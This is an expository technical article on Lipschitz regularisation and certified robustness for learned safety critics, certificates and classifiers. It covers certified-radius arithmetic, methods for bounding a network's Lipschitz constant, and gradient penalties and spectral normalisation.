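# Lipschitz regularisation for learned safety components

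## Learned safety components and what a Lipschitz bound promises

Lipschitz regularisation is a family of methods for training neural networks that limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. The limit is a number called the Lipschitz constant. It can be used to calculate how far an input must move before its score can cross a threshold. If you divide the gap between the score and the threshold by the constant, the input must move at least that far.

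A Lipschitz bound is most useful where other systems depend on the network's output. A learned safety component is a trained model whose output is used to score, block, correct or certify the behaviour of another system. These components can be critics, certificates or classifiers, and a Lipschitz bound serves a somewhat different purpose in each.

### Critics, certificates and classifiers

A critic assigns a number to a state, an action or an output, and another system then optimises that number or acts on it. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic for a robot arm that picks up a bag using camera images. Without intervention, the arm's controller spills the contents. The critic takes a candidate movement and a compressed version of the current camera view, and returns a score that is positive if the arm could still avoid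 a spill after that movement and negative if it could not. A safety filter then uses the score to check the controller's proposed action and changes the action when it looks unsafe.

The meaning of the number varies between designs. In *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn on real hardware, it is the probability of a future safety violation, with later violations counting for less, so an action that is harmless now but leads to a violation later still gets a high risk score. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will avoid failure over the next stretch of time, and includes a smoothness term in the training objective.

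There are two common ways to put a critic to work, which Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, describe in their review of earlier filters. One is to switch to a fallback controller when the score gets too low. The other is to look for the action closest to the proposed one that still meets a condition on the score. (Their own filter learns the correction directly. On a real robot hand holding objects such as a wineglass or a lightbulb, it cut drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached slipped from 95.2% to 91.5%.)

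A learned certificate is a network that satisfies conditions which prove a system is safe or stable. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys the main types. A Lyapunov function is like a measure of stored energy. If its value keeps falling along every path the system can take, the system settles at its target. A barrier function defines a set of states that the system never has to leave if it is properly controlled. Engineers have used learned certificates for walking robots and for flying quadrotors through turbulent propeller wash.

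Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, trained a network to prove that a simulated freeway never becomes too crowded. The model has 1,000 traffic densities, each between 0 and 50. All of them start at 5 or below, and the system is unsafe if any one exceeds 40. The network assigns a number to every possible traffic state. The starting states must fall on one side of a level and the unsafe states on the other, and no step of the model may move the traffic from the safe side to the unsafe side. By induction, traffic that starts on the safe side then stays there. (The freeway proof replaces the condition on single steps with a version that covers many time steps at once.) Training took about nine minutes and 151,001 simulator queries. Many other neural barrier methods need a Lipschitz bound, but this proof does not because it relies on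 a special property of traffic, that more cars now never means fewer cars later.

Critics and certificates both turn a state into a number, but they differ in what has been proved about that number. *FAITH* (2026), which presents a filtering method for high-dimensional systems, describes its critic as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate, because the critic's training target can differ from the true safety value and the network adds further errors.

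A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as permitted and forbidden, or car and no car. An everyday example is a camera system that detects the vehicle ahead. Some early evidence of how badly classifiers can fail came from a car recogniser. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that the recogniser correctly labelled as cars and altered each one so slightly that the difference was hard to see. The recogniser no longer detected a car in the altered photographs.

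### How a small change flips an answer

Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and they succeeded on every network and sample they tried. For example, they got AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures of various things "ostrich".

These inputs rarely arise by chance. Szegedy and colleagues added enough random noise to handwritten digits to make them hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Deliberately chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. So even a thorough test with noisy inputs can miss the problem completely.

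In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why tiny changes have such large effects that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a score adds up $n$ input values, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. If every input changes by a small amount $\varepsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every change raises the score, and the total increase is $\varepsilon m n$. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.01, the score rises by 10. Random noise has little effect because its changes mostly cancel out. Using this idea, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that a large image network gave to a photograph by altering each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

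*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a single picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It plots the margin, the gap between the winning class's score and the runner-up's, as the picture is moved in the direction of the decision boundary and in a random direction. For ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, the margin is 10.2 at the original picture but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a 1-Lipschitz network, one whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the margin declines slowly, and the decision provably cannot change within a distance of about 0.24.

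That certified distance corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34, by a formula derived below. The ordinary network's margin was thirty times larger, but a perturbation less than a third of that distance erased it. This is only one image, but in general a margin is meaningful as a safety reserve only if one knows how fast it can shrink as the input changes.

### The Lipschitz constant of a network

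The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. The bars stand for distance, here ordinary Euclidean distance. On a graph of a function of one variable, $L$ is the steepest slope of any line joining two points of the curve. The sine function has $L = 1$. The square root has no Lipschitz constant on the interval from 0 to 1, because it becomes infinitely steep near zero.

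For a neural network, we build up the constant layer by layer. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector. The fixed vector cancels when we subtract one output from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on $W$. It is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch any vector, called the spectral norm of $W$, and it equals the largest singular value of $W$. For example, a matrix that triples lengths along one axis and halves them along the other has spectral norm 3. Simple non-linear steps sit between the linear layers. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. This never moves two points further apart, so its constant is 1.

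When one function feeds another, their constants multiply. If $g$ has constant $L_1$ and $f$ has constant $L_2$, then

$$\|f(g(x)) - f(g(x'))\| \le L_2\,\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le L_2 L_1\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The product of the layers' constants is therefore an upper bound on the constant of the whole network, but it can be very large. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet. None exceeded 11, but their product is about 790,000. The product describes a worst case in which each layer stretches the signal along exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. A trained network may contain no such path, so there may be no real input change that grows by that factor. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

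Nearly every network built from standard feed-forward layers has a finite Lipschitz constant (the attention layers used in language models are an exception). Multiplying the layers' constants together gives an upper bound on it that is easy to compute but usually too loose to be useful. One way around this is to give every layer a constant of at most 1, so that their product, and therefore the whole network's constant, is also at most 1 at any depth. Brau and colleagues report that this design is by far the most common.

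### From a margin to a certified radius

Take a component with a single score $s(x)$, a threshold $t$ and a known constant $L$. Suppose some other input $x'$ falls on the opposite side of the threshold. The score must then have changed by at least the margin, $|s(x) - t|$. By the definition of $L$, it can have changed by at most $L\,\|x - x'\|$. Putting these together,

$$\|x - x'\| \ge \frac{|s(x) - t|}{L}.$$

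The right-hand side is the certified radius, and no input change shorter than this can alter the decision. With $L = 2$, a threshold of 0.5 and a score of 0.9, the margin is 0.4, so the input must move at least 0.2 to cross the threshold. If $L$ were 20, the radius would be only 0.02. The formula holds for any upper bound on $L$, although a looser bound gives a smaller radius. Using a value below $L$ invalidates the guarantee.

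With several classes the argument needs one more step, because the winner's score can fall while a rival's rises. Suppose the input moves by a distance $\varepsilon$. The whole vector of scores then moves by at most $L\varepsilon$. If the winner loses $a$ and the rival gains $b$, we have $a^2 + b^2 \le L^2\varepsilon^2$, and under that restriction $a + b$ is largest when the two are equal, which gives $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$. The margin $M$ cannot shrink faster than this, so the certified radius is

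$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this version in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ is specific to Euclidean distance, and other ways of measuring distance give a different factor. The formula also gives a lower bound on how steep the ResNet-56 in the plot is. Its margin of 10.2 vanishes within a distance of 0.07, so $L$ must be at least about 100.

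Computing the radius takes a single pass through the network, since the margin comes from the network's scores and $L$ stays fixed after training. A certificate for a controller can use the same arithmetic. If a barrier function clears its threshold by some amount at a sampled state, it must also clear it everywhere within a distance of that amount divided by $L$ from the state, so a finite number of checks can cover a continuous region.

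The Lipschitz bound applies to the score. The thresholded decision cannot be Lipschitz unless it never changes. If two inputs a distance $d$ apart lie on either side of the boundary, the decision, written as 0 or 1, differs by 1. The slope between them is therefore $1/d$, which grows without limit as the inputs approach each other. Researchers use "Lipschitz classifier" to mean a classifier whose underlying scores are Lipschitz. No value of $L$ protects inputs close to the boundary. In the example above, an input with a score of 0.51 has a radius of only 0.005.

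### Robust, certifiable and correct

A model is robust at an input if no change up to a stated size alters its decision. It is certifiable if a program can compute, from the model itself, a distance within which the decision cannot change. Brau and colleagues stress that neither property implies the other. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be very hard to fool, yet there may be no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, but if that distance is small, a small change can still alter the decision.

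For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of 0.012. The smallest successful attacks they found on it had a median size of 0.97, about eighty times as large. For any given input, the true distance to the boundary lies between the certified radius and the size of the attack, so a tiny certified radius is weak evidence that a model is fragile. Most of the gap came from a loose bound on $L$. Training the same network to keep its margins large relative to $L$ raised the median certified radius to 1.02.

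A certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. Suppose the robot's critic gives a score of 0.9 to a grasp that will spill the bag. With $L = 2$ and a threshold of 0.5, the certificate proves that the critic will also approve everything within 0.2 of that bad grasp. In the extreme case, a critic that returns 0.9 for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero and an unlimited certified radius, but it is useless because it can't distinguish good grasps from bad ones. Training can push a critic toward this extreme. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions become the best solution if the required radius is large enough.

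Certifying that a prediction is correct would require knowing the true answer when the model is used, which no current method provides. Researchers therefore assess correctness on labelled test data. The usual measure, certified robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least a stated size.

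## Choosing the distance and measuring how steep a network is

A certified radius is a distance, so its meaning depends on how we choose to measure the distance between two inputs. The Lipschitz constant depends on the same choice.

### Distances and units

Most certificates for images use Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$), the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. The main alternative is the maximum-change distance ($\ell_\infty$), the largest change to any single value. If an attacker changes each of $n$ values by the same amount $\delta$, the maximum change is $\delta$ but the Euclidean distance is $\delta\sqrt{n}$. A Euclidean radius of $r$ therefore allows a change of only $r/\sqrt{n}$ per value when all values change equally.

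Radii are easier to judge in grey levels, the 256 steps an ordinary image file uses to record each value. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) uses the common test radii of 1.58 on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and 36/255 on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 36/255 is 36 grey levels. The last row of the table applies the same radius to a typical full-sized input.

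| Images | Values per image | Euclidean radius | Grey levels per value, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 grey | 784 | 1.58 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 36/255 | 0.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 64×64 colour | 12,288 | 36/255 | 0.32 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 36/255 | 0.09 |

An attacker can spread the change over many values or concentrate it in a few. With a radius of 36 grey levels, the attacker can change 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by one level each, or change a single value by 36 levels.

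Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, applies the $\sqrt{n}$ rule to compare tools that use different distances, converting a Euclidean radius of 0.141 on CIFAR-10 into a maximum change of 0.00254. Every picture within that maximum change also lies within the Euclidean radius, so the Euclidean certificate covers it. The Euclidean ball also contains pictures outside that maximum change, such as the original with one value moved by 36 levels. Typical sizes also differ greatly between the two distances. A maximum-change attack that moves every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 17 levels has a Euclidean length of about 3.7, which is 26 times the certified radius in the table.

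Preprocessing can change the units unnoticed. Many image networks subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by the channel's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 in every channel, this step stretches all distances by a factor of four, and a radius of 0.2 at the network's input is only 0.05 in raw pixels. A robot's state may also mix metres, radians and metres per second, and plain Euclidean distance treats one unit of each as equally large. A weighted distance fixes this. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) note in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that their bounding method, described below, extends to such weights.

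There is no natural way to change a word by 0.01, so for text researchers can count edits instead. For images, they can also measure distance inside a trained network, as LPIPS does, in the hope that it matches human perception better than pixel differences do. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites a classifier by Voráček and Hein that reached 40.5% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under LPIPS, while an ordinary network with adversarial training kept only 9.8% accuracy under attack. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how well the learned distance matches human perception. If LPIPS rates two pictures as far apart when a person would call them identical, the certificate does not cover the change from one to the other.

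### Bounds that start after the encoder

A Lipschitz bound covers only the part of the pipeline it was imposed on. Many safety components, including the critic for the bag-carrying robot, place a small scoring network, or head, on top of a large encoder, which compresses the raw input into a shorter list of numbers called an embedding. Even if the head is 1-Lipschitz, an encoder with no known bound may turn a barely visible change in the camera image into a large change in the embedding, and the score can change by as much.

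Khan and colleagues studied this problem in prototype classifiers. Their classifier stores one example image per class, encodes it, and gives each new input the label of the nearest example in the embedding space. Suppose the nearest example of the right class is at distance 1 and the nearest example of any other class is at distance 3. Moving the input's embedding by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so closing the gap of 2 takes a move of at least 1. The certified radius is therefore 1 in the embedding space, not in the input space.

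To convert the certified radius at the embedding into one at the raw input, we need a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the encoder. If the head's decision is safe within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the embedding, and the encoder stretches distances by at most $L$, then an input change shorter than $\varepsilon/L$ moves the embedding by less than $\varepsilon$. The full pipeline therefore has a certified radius of $\varepsilon/L$. With $L = 100$, a radius of 1 at the embedding becomes 0.01 at the input.

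Shrinking the embedding makes $L$ smaller but doesn't help. If we multiply every embedding by 0.1, $L$ falls tenfold, but so do all the distances to the stored examples, so $\varepsilon/L$ stays the same. The encoder needs to keep the classes far apart relative to how much it stretches small changes.

Khan and colleagues trained their encoders towards a target of $L = 0.032$. For each training image, they sampled a noisy neighbour and penalised the encoder if the two embeddings were too far apart. On MNIST, the resulting prototype classifier kept about 53% accuracy under a strong attack that could change every pixel by 0.2, while the accuracy of every model without the penalty fell to nearly zero. But at the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the target. The average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, about two and a half times the target. Khan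 and colleagues therefore describe the models' robustness as empirical and say that $\varepsilon/L$ is not a certified radius for them.

### Why the exact constant is out of reach

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, start from the classical fact that a network's Lipschitz constant equals the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian over all inputs. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input coordinate. For a network that outputs a single score, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the steepest gradient.

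In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to one matrix, and we can compute its spectral norm. But the number of on-off patterns doubles with each added neuron, so twenty neurons have about a million patterns and a hundred have about $10^{30}$. Some of these patterns may not occur for any input.

No efficient algorithm can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of every network unless P = NP. Scaman and Virmaux proved that deciding whether the constant is below a given number is NP-hard, even for a network with only two weight matrices and one layer of ReLUs between them. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several exact solvers, based on mixed-integer programming and on branch-and-bound search, but all of them can take exponential time. For networks of practical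 size, people use an upper bound instead.

### How loose the layer product can be

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the weakness. Its first matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, then comes a ReLU, and its last matrix halves the first coordinate and doubles the second:

$$f(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} x \right).$$

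Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the layer product is 4. But the doubling and halving cancel in each coordinate, so $f$ is the same function as a plain ReLU, whose constant is 1. Any radius we computed from the layer product would be a quarter of the radius we would get from the true constant.

Scaman and Virmaux estimated how much the product overstates a network's steepness when the layers' directions of greatest stretch do not line up. They assumed that these directions are random and that one direction dominates in each layer. In high dimensions, each ReLU layer then makes the product too large by a factor of about $\pi$. A network with five weight matrices has four ReLU layers, so its bound is about $\pi^4 \approx 97$ times too high. Trained layers are neither random nor dominated by one direction, so this is an idealised estimate of how much a better method could tighten the bound.

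### Measuring one layer from below and from above

The layer product uses the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which we have to approximate step by step for large matrices. Power iteration does this with a single vector. It multiplies the vector by the matrix, records how much the length grew, rescales the vector to length 1, multiplies it by the transposed matrix, rescales it again, and repeats. The vector gradually turns towards the direction of greatest stretch.

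The matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal has spectral norm 3. Multiplying the vector $(1, 1)$ by this matrix gives $(3, 1)$, and the length grows from $\sqrt{2}$ to $\sqrt{10}$, a factor of 2.24. Multiplying again gives a vector in the direction of $(9, 1)$, and the length grows by a factor of 2.86. Each factor estimates the spectral norm from the stretch of a single vector, so it cannot exceed the maximum stretch, which is 3.

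Gram iteration works on the whole matrix, starting from its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. The method then replaces the matrix $W$ by $W^\top W$, which squares every singular value. It takes the Frobenius norm again and undoes the squaring with a square root. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value much larger than the rest, so the overestimate shrinks quickly. For our matrix, the first estimate is $\sqrt{9+1} = 3.16$. After one squaring, the diagonal holds 9 and 1, and the estimate is $\sqrt{\sqrt{82}} = 3.009$.

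| Estimate | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| Second | 2.86 | 3.009 |
| Third | 2.98 | 3.0001 |

The radius formula needs an upper bound on $L$, so an error in the estimate is safe only if it is an overestimate. The first Gram value would make the radius about 5% too small. The first power value would make it 34% too large, and a certifier could certify inputs whose classification an attacker can still change. An unlucky starting vector is worse, because power iteration on this matrix returns 1 at every step if it starts from $(0, 1)$.

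Power iteration remains popular because it takes little computation. It needs only matrix-vector products, and Scaman and Virmaux showed how to compute these for a convolution with ordinary gradient code, without building its huge matrix. Gram iteration takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices, but a certifier needs to run it only once per trained network. Murray's version, which also tracks rounding errors, took 19.5 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network on a laptop. Power iteration is therefore reasonable during training, where the estimate only guides weight updates, but the certificate should rely on an upper bound.

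### Tighter bounds for the whole network

Perfect spectral norms still leave the layer product at 4 in the two-neuron example. A better bound has to look at neighbouring layers together.

One cheap way to do so is to split each ReLU into a straight line and a remainder. A ReLU has slope between 0 and 1, so if we subtract a line of slope ½, the remainder has slope between −½ and ½. The straight parts of two layers with matrices $W_0$ and $W_1$ now combine into a single matrix $\tfrac12 W_1 W_0$, and we can multiply the two matrices before taking the norm, which lets their stretches cancel. The bound becomes

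$$\tfrac12\|W_1 W_0\| + \tfrac12\|W_1\|\,\|W_0\|.$$

In the example this is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 2.5$. The method is called LipLT, and Fazlyab and colleagues proved in a 2023 paper that its bound is never larger than the layer product. They also bounded the difference between two class scores directly, because the margin is that difference. On one of their MNIST networks, the usual bound on how fast the margin can change, $\sqrt{2}$ times the layer product, was about 2,760. LipLT reduced it to 420, and applying LipLT to each pair of classes reduced the average to 64. The network and its margins did not change, so the certified radii grew roughly fortyfold only because the bound was tighter.

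LipSDP, the method from the 2019 paper by Fazlyab and colleagues, gets more out of the same fact about slopes. Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. Write $\Delta z_i$ for the resulting difference just before the ReLU of neuron $i$, and $\Delta a_i$ for the difference just after it. Since the slope lies between 0 and 1, $\Delta a_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta z_i$, and therefore

$$\Delta a_i\,(\Delta z_i - \Delta a_i) \ge 0.$$

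Now give each neuron a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and suppose that, for all possible $\Delta x$ and $\Delta a$,

$$\|W_1 \Delta a\|^2 - L^2\|\Delta x\|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta a_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta a_i) \le 0.$$

The sum is never negative for a real ReLU layer, so the first two terms must add up to zero or less. This means that the output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input. The condition holds for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta a$ if one matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Semidefinite programming, a standard kind of convex optimisation, finds the weights that allow the smallest $L$.

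In the two-neuron example, with weights 0.25 and 4, we can prove the exact answer, $L = 1$. The terms for the first neuron reduce to $-(\Delta x_1 - \tfrac12\Delta a_1)^2$ and those for the second to $-(\Delta x_2 - 2\Delta a_2)^2$, and neither can be positive. The layer product gave a bound of 4, and LipLT gave 2.5.

The 2019 paper also included a version with extra weights that couple pairs of neurons, which gave its tightest bounds. Later researchers found counterexamples to that version, so an auditor should use the one above, with one weight per neuron. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) also uses one weight per neuron for this reason.

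### Making semidefinite bounds scale

The computation LipSDP needs grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling that number requires about eight times as much computation. Most successors use the fact that any weights satisfying the inequality give a valid bound, even if they are not optimal. ECLipsE builds such weights without solving the full problem, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes ECLipsE's bounds as nearly as tight as LipSDP's. The same paper describes EP-LipSDP, which recasts the problem in terms of eigenvalues and keeps the optimal bound.

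ul Abdeen and colleagues took a more radical route in order to use such constraints during training. They split the problem into one condition per layer, that $\tau I - W^\top W$ has no negative eigenvalue. The smallest $\tau$ that satisfies it is the squared spectral norm of the layer. They then test the condition only on a small random set of directions, a technique known as sketching. When they trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, this took 26 minutes and 5.4 GB of memory, against about eight hours and 117 GB for LipDiff, an earlier semidefinite method.

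In exchange, sketching gives up the interaction between layers, so the final bound is a layer product again. The paper equates this product with the LipSDP bound, but they can differ, as in the two-neuron example, where the product is 4 and the LipSDP bound is 1. The random directions may also miss the worst one. If we test the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal only along $(1, 1)$, the condition holds with $\tau = 5$, which gives a spectral norm of 2.24 instead of 3, the same underestimate as the first step of power iteration. ul Abdeen and colleagues claim validity only "with high probability". Running Gram iteration on each layer at the end would give a guaranteed bound.

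Sketching made the computation feasible, but the network was still much too steep to certify. Even if the reported bound of about 65,000 for ResNet-18 is correct, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of roughly 0.0001. That is far too small to cover a change of one grey level in a single pixel, the smallest change an image file can record.

### Local bounds

A global Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest part of the input space, which may be far from the inputs that matter. A local bound covers only a region around one input. For example, the score $10 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 5)$ has a global constant of 10, but for inputs within 2 of $x = 1$ the neuron stays off, so the local constant is 0. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) builds this into LipSDP by giving each neuron its own range of slopes, and narrower ranges give tighter bounds. The slope is exactly 1 for a neuron that stays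 on throughout the region and exactly 0 for one that stays off. The method can also bound the effect of chosen inputs on chosen outputs, so an auditor could use it to limit how much one sensor can change a safety score.

A local certificate is valid only within the region where the local constant holds. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of the region's radius and the margin divided by the local constant. In the example, the local constant is 0, so the output does not change within 2 of the starting point, and the certified radius is 2.

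In Murray's experiments, a global Lipschitz certificate for a CIFAR-10 network covered 46.1% of test pictures at a radius of 0.141, and attacks succeeded on at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% were neither certified nor broken. Some of these may be fragile in ways the attacks did not find, but Murray takes the gap as a sign that the global bound is loose.

Local analysis does not always give better results than a global bound. Murray also ran DeepPoly, a verifier that tracks the possible range of every neuron around each input. Ignoring rounding errors, DeepPoly reached a certified robust accuracy of 41.3% on CIFAR-10, against 36.0% for the global bound. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it reached 49.4% against 79.5%, even though it only had to cover the smaller maximum-change region. The comparison favours the global method, because the networks were trained for global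 Lipschitz certificates. The global check was also faster, taking a few milliseconds per picture on a laptop, while DeepPoly took roughly 100 to 600 on a data-centre graphics processor. A filter that has to act many times a second may not have time for a local analysis of each input.

### What sampled slopes can show

Measuring the gradient at many inputs gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$, because $L$ is the largest gradient length over all inputs and the sample may miss the steepest ones. Suppose a score on the interval from 0 to 1 is flat except for a steep ramp of width 0.01. A hundred random samples all miss the ramp with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With thousands of input dimensions, steep regions can be much harder to hit.

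The same caution applies to Khan and colleagues' average stretch between noisy neighbours, because an average is an even weaker estimate than the largest value in the sample. On MNIST the average was 0.028, below the target of 0.032, yet a quarter of the pairs exceeded the target.

Sampling is still useful alongside an upper bound. If the steepest sampled slope is 5 and a proven bound is 6, the true constant lies between them, so a better method would gain little. Sampling can also refute a claimed constant, because a single pair of inputs with a steeper slope disproves it.

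## Spectral normalisation and gradient penalties

Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation stop a network from becoming too steep during training, with little extra computation. A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss that penalises unwanted slopes at sampled inputs, and spectral normalisation rescales the weight matrices. Both became popular through generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce synthetic images by training two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns by following the slope of the discriminator's output towards images that score as more real. If the discriminator separates the two kinds of image perfectly, its output can become flat around the generated ones, leaving the generator no slope to follow.

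### Wasserstein critics and weight clipping

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to move one onto the other, where effort is the amount moved times the distance. If all the real data sit at 3 on a line and all the generated data sit at 0, the distance is 3. A classical theorem gives the same number in another form:

$$W(P, Q) = \max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[f(x)].$$

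The Wasserstein-1 distance is the largest difference in average score that a 1-Lipschitz critic can produce between the two distributions. In the example, $f(x) = x$ produces a difference of 3. Without the constraint, $f(x) = 100x$ would produce a difference of 300, and there would be no maximum. The constrained critic also gives the generator a slope of 1 everywhere from 0 to 3.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou built the Wasserstein GAN on this idea in 2017. They constrained the critic by weight clipping, which, after each update, resets any weight outside $[-c, c]$ to the nearer endpoint. This guarantees a finite Lipschitz constant, but $c$ controls it poorly. For example, with $c = 0.01$, a 512×512 matrix whose weights are all 0.01 has a spectral norm of 5.12, but giving those weights random signs reduces the norm to about 0.45.

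The matrix with equal weights reaches the larger norm by responding to a single feature, the sum of its inputs. Clipping therefore pushes a critic that needs steep slopes towards using few features. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipped critics learned overly simple functions on toy datasets. They also trained 12-layer critics with $c$ set to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and in each case the gradients grew or shrank exponentially as they passed back through the layers.

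### The gradient penalty

Gulrajani and colleagues dropped clipping and added a term to the critic's loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[D(\tilde{x})] - \mathbb{E}[D(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla D(\hat{x})\| - 1)^2\big].$$

Here $D$ is the critic, $x$ is a real image and $\tilde{x}$ a generated one. The first two terms reward a large gap in average score. The third pushes the length of the gradient towards 1 at points on the straight line between a real image and a generated one, $\hat{x} = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)\tilde{x}$, where $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. "Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" uses $\lambda = 10$ throughout.

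The penalty uses these lines and a target of 1 because, under mild conditions, the ideal critic's gradient has length 1 along the lines that join each generated point to the real point it would move to in the optimal transport plan. That plan is not available during training, so the algorithm joins random pairs of real and generated points instead. The justification for random pairing is that it worked well in experiments.

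Even at the sampled points, the critic can exceed the limit, because training balances the penalty against the rest of the loss. Suppose the critic in the one-dimensional example is $D(x) = wx$. The loss is then $-3w + 10(w-1)^2$, which is smallest at $w = 1.15$. The trained critic is therefore 15% steeper than the limit, and a larger gap between the distributions would increase the excess.

A one-sided variant, $\max(0, \|\nabla D(\hat{x})\| - 1)^2$, penalises only gradients with norm above 1. Gulrajani and colleagues compared the two on 174 architectures and reported that the two-sided version scored higher in 100 trials and the one-sided in 77, although these counts add up to more than 174. The difference was not statistically significant. The one-sided version usually suits a safety score better, because a Lipschitz bound is only an upper limit and a score that is rightly flat far from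 danger does not need a slope of 1 there.

The penalty requires extra computation because training differentiates twice. One backward pass computes the slope with respect to the input, and another computes how that slope depends on the weights. This rarely causes problems with ReLU, although its slope jumps at zero. Gulrajani and colleagues could not train networks with ELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, until they replaced it with a similar function that has no kink in its derivative. They also had to remove batch normalisation from the critic because it makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch.

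In their main experiment, they sampled 200 architectures and trained each on small ImageNet images, once as a standard GAN and once with the penalty. They counted a run as successful if its Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, exceeded 5. The penalised version alone succeeded on 147 architectures, both versions succeeded on 42, and both failed on 11.

### Spectral normalisation

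Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, constrained the weights instead of the slopes. Each training update handles a weight matrix $W$ as follows:

1. Run one round of power iteration on $W$, starting from the vector stored at the previous update, to estimate its spectral norm $\sigma$.
2. Use $W/\sigma$ in place of $W$ when computing the network's output.
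3. Update $W$ by gradient descent, differentiating through the division by $\sigma$.
4. Store the new vector for the next update.

One round of power iteration is enough in practice because $W$ changes little between updates. If every $\sigma$ is exact, the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Unlike weight clipping, dividing by $\sigma$ does not favour matrices that respond to few features, because a matrix can have many singular values equal to 1 and still satisfy the constraint.

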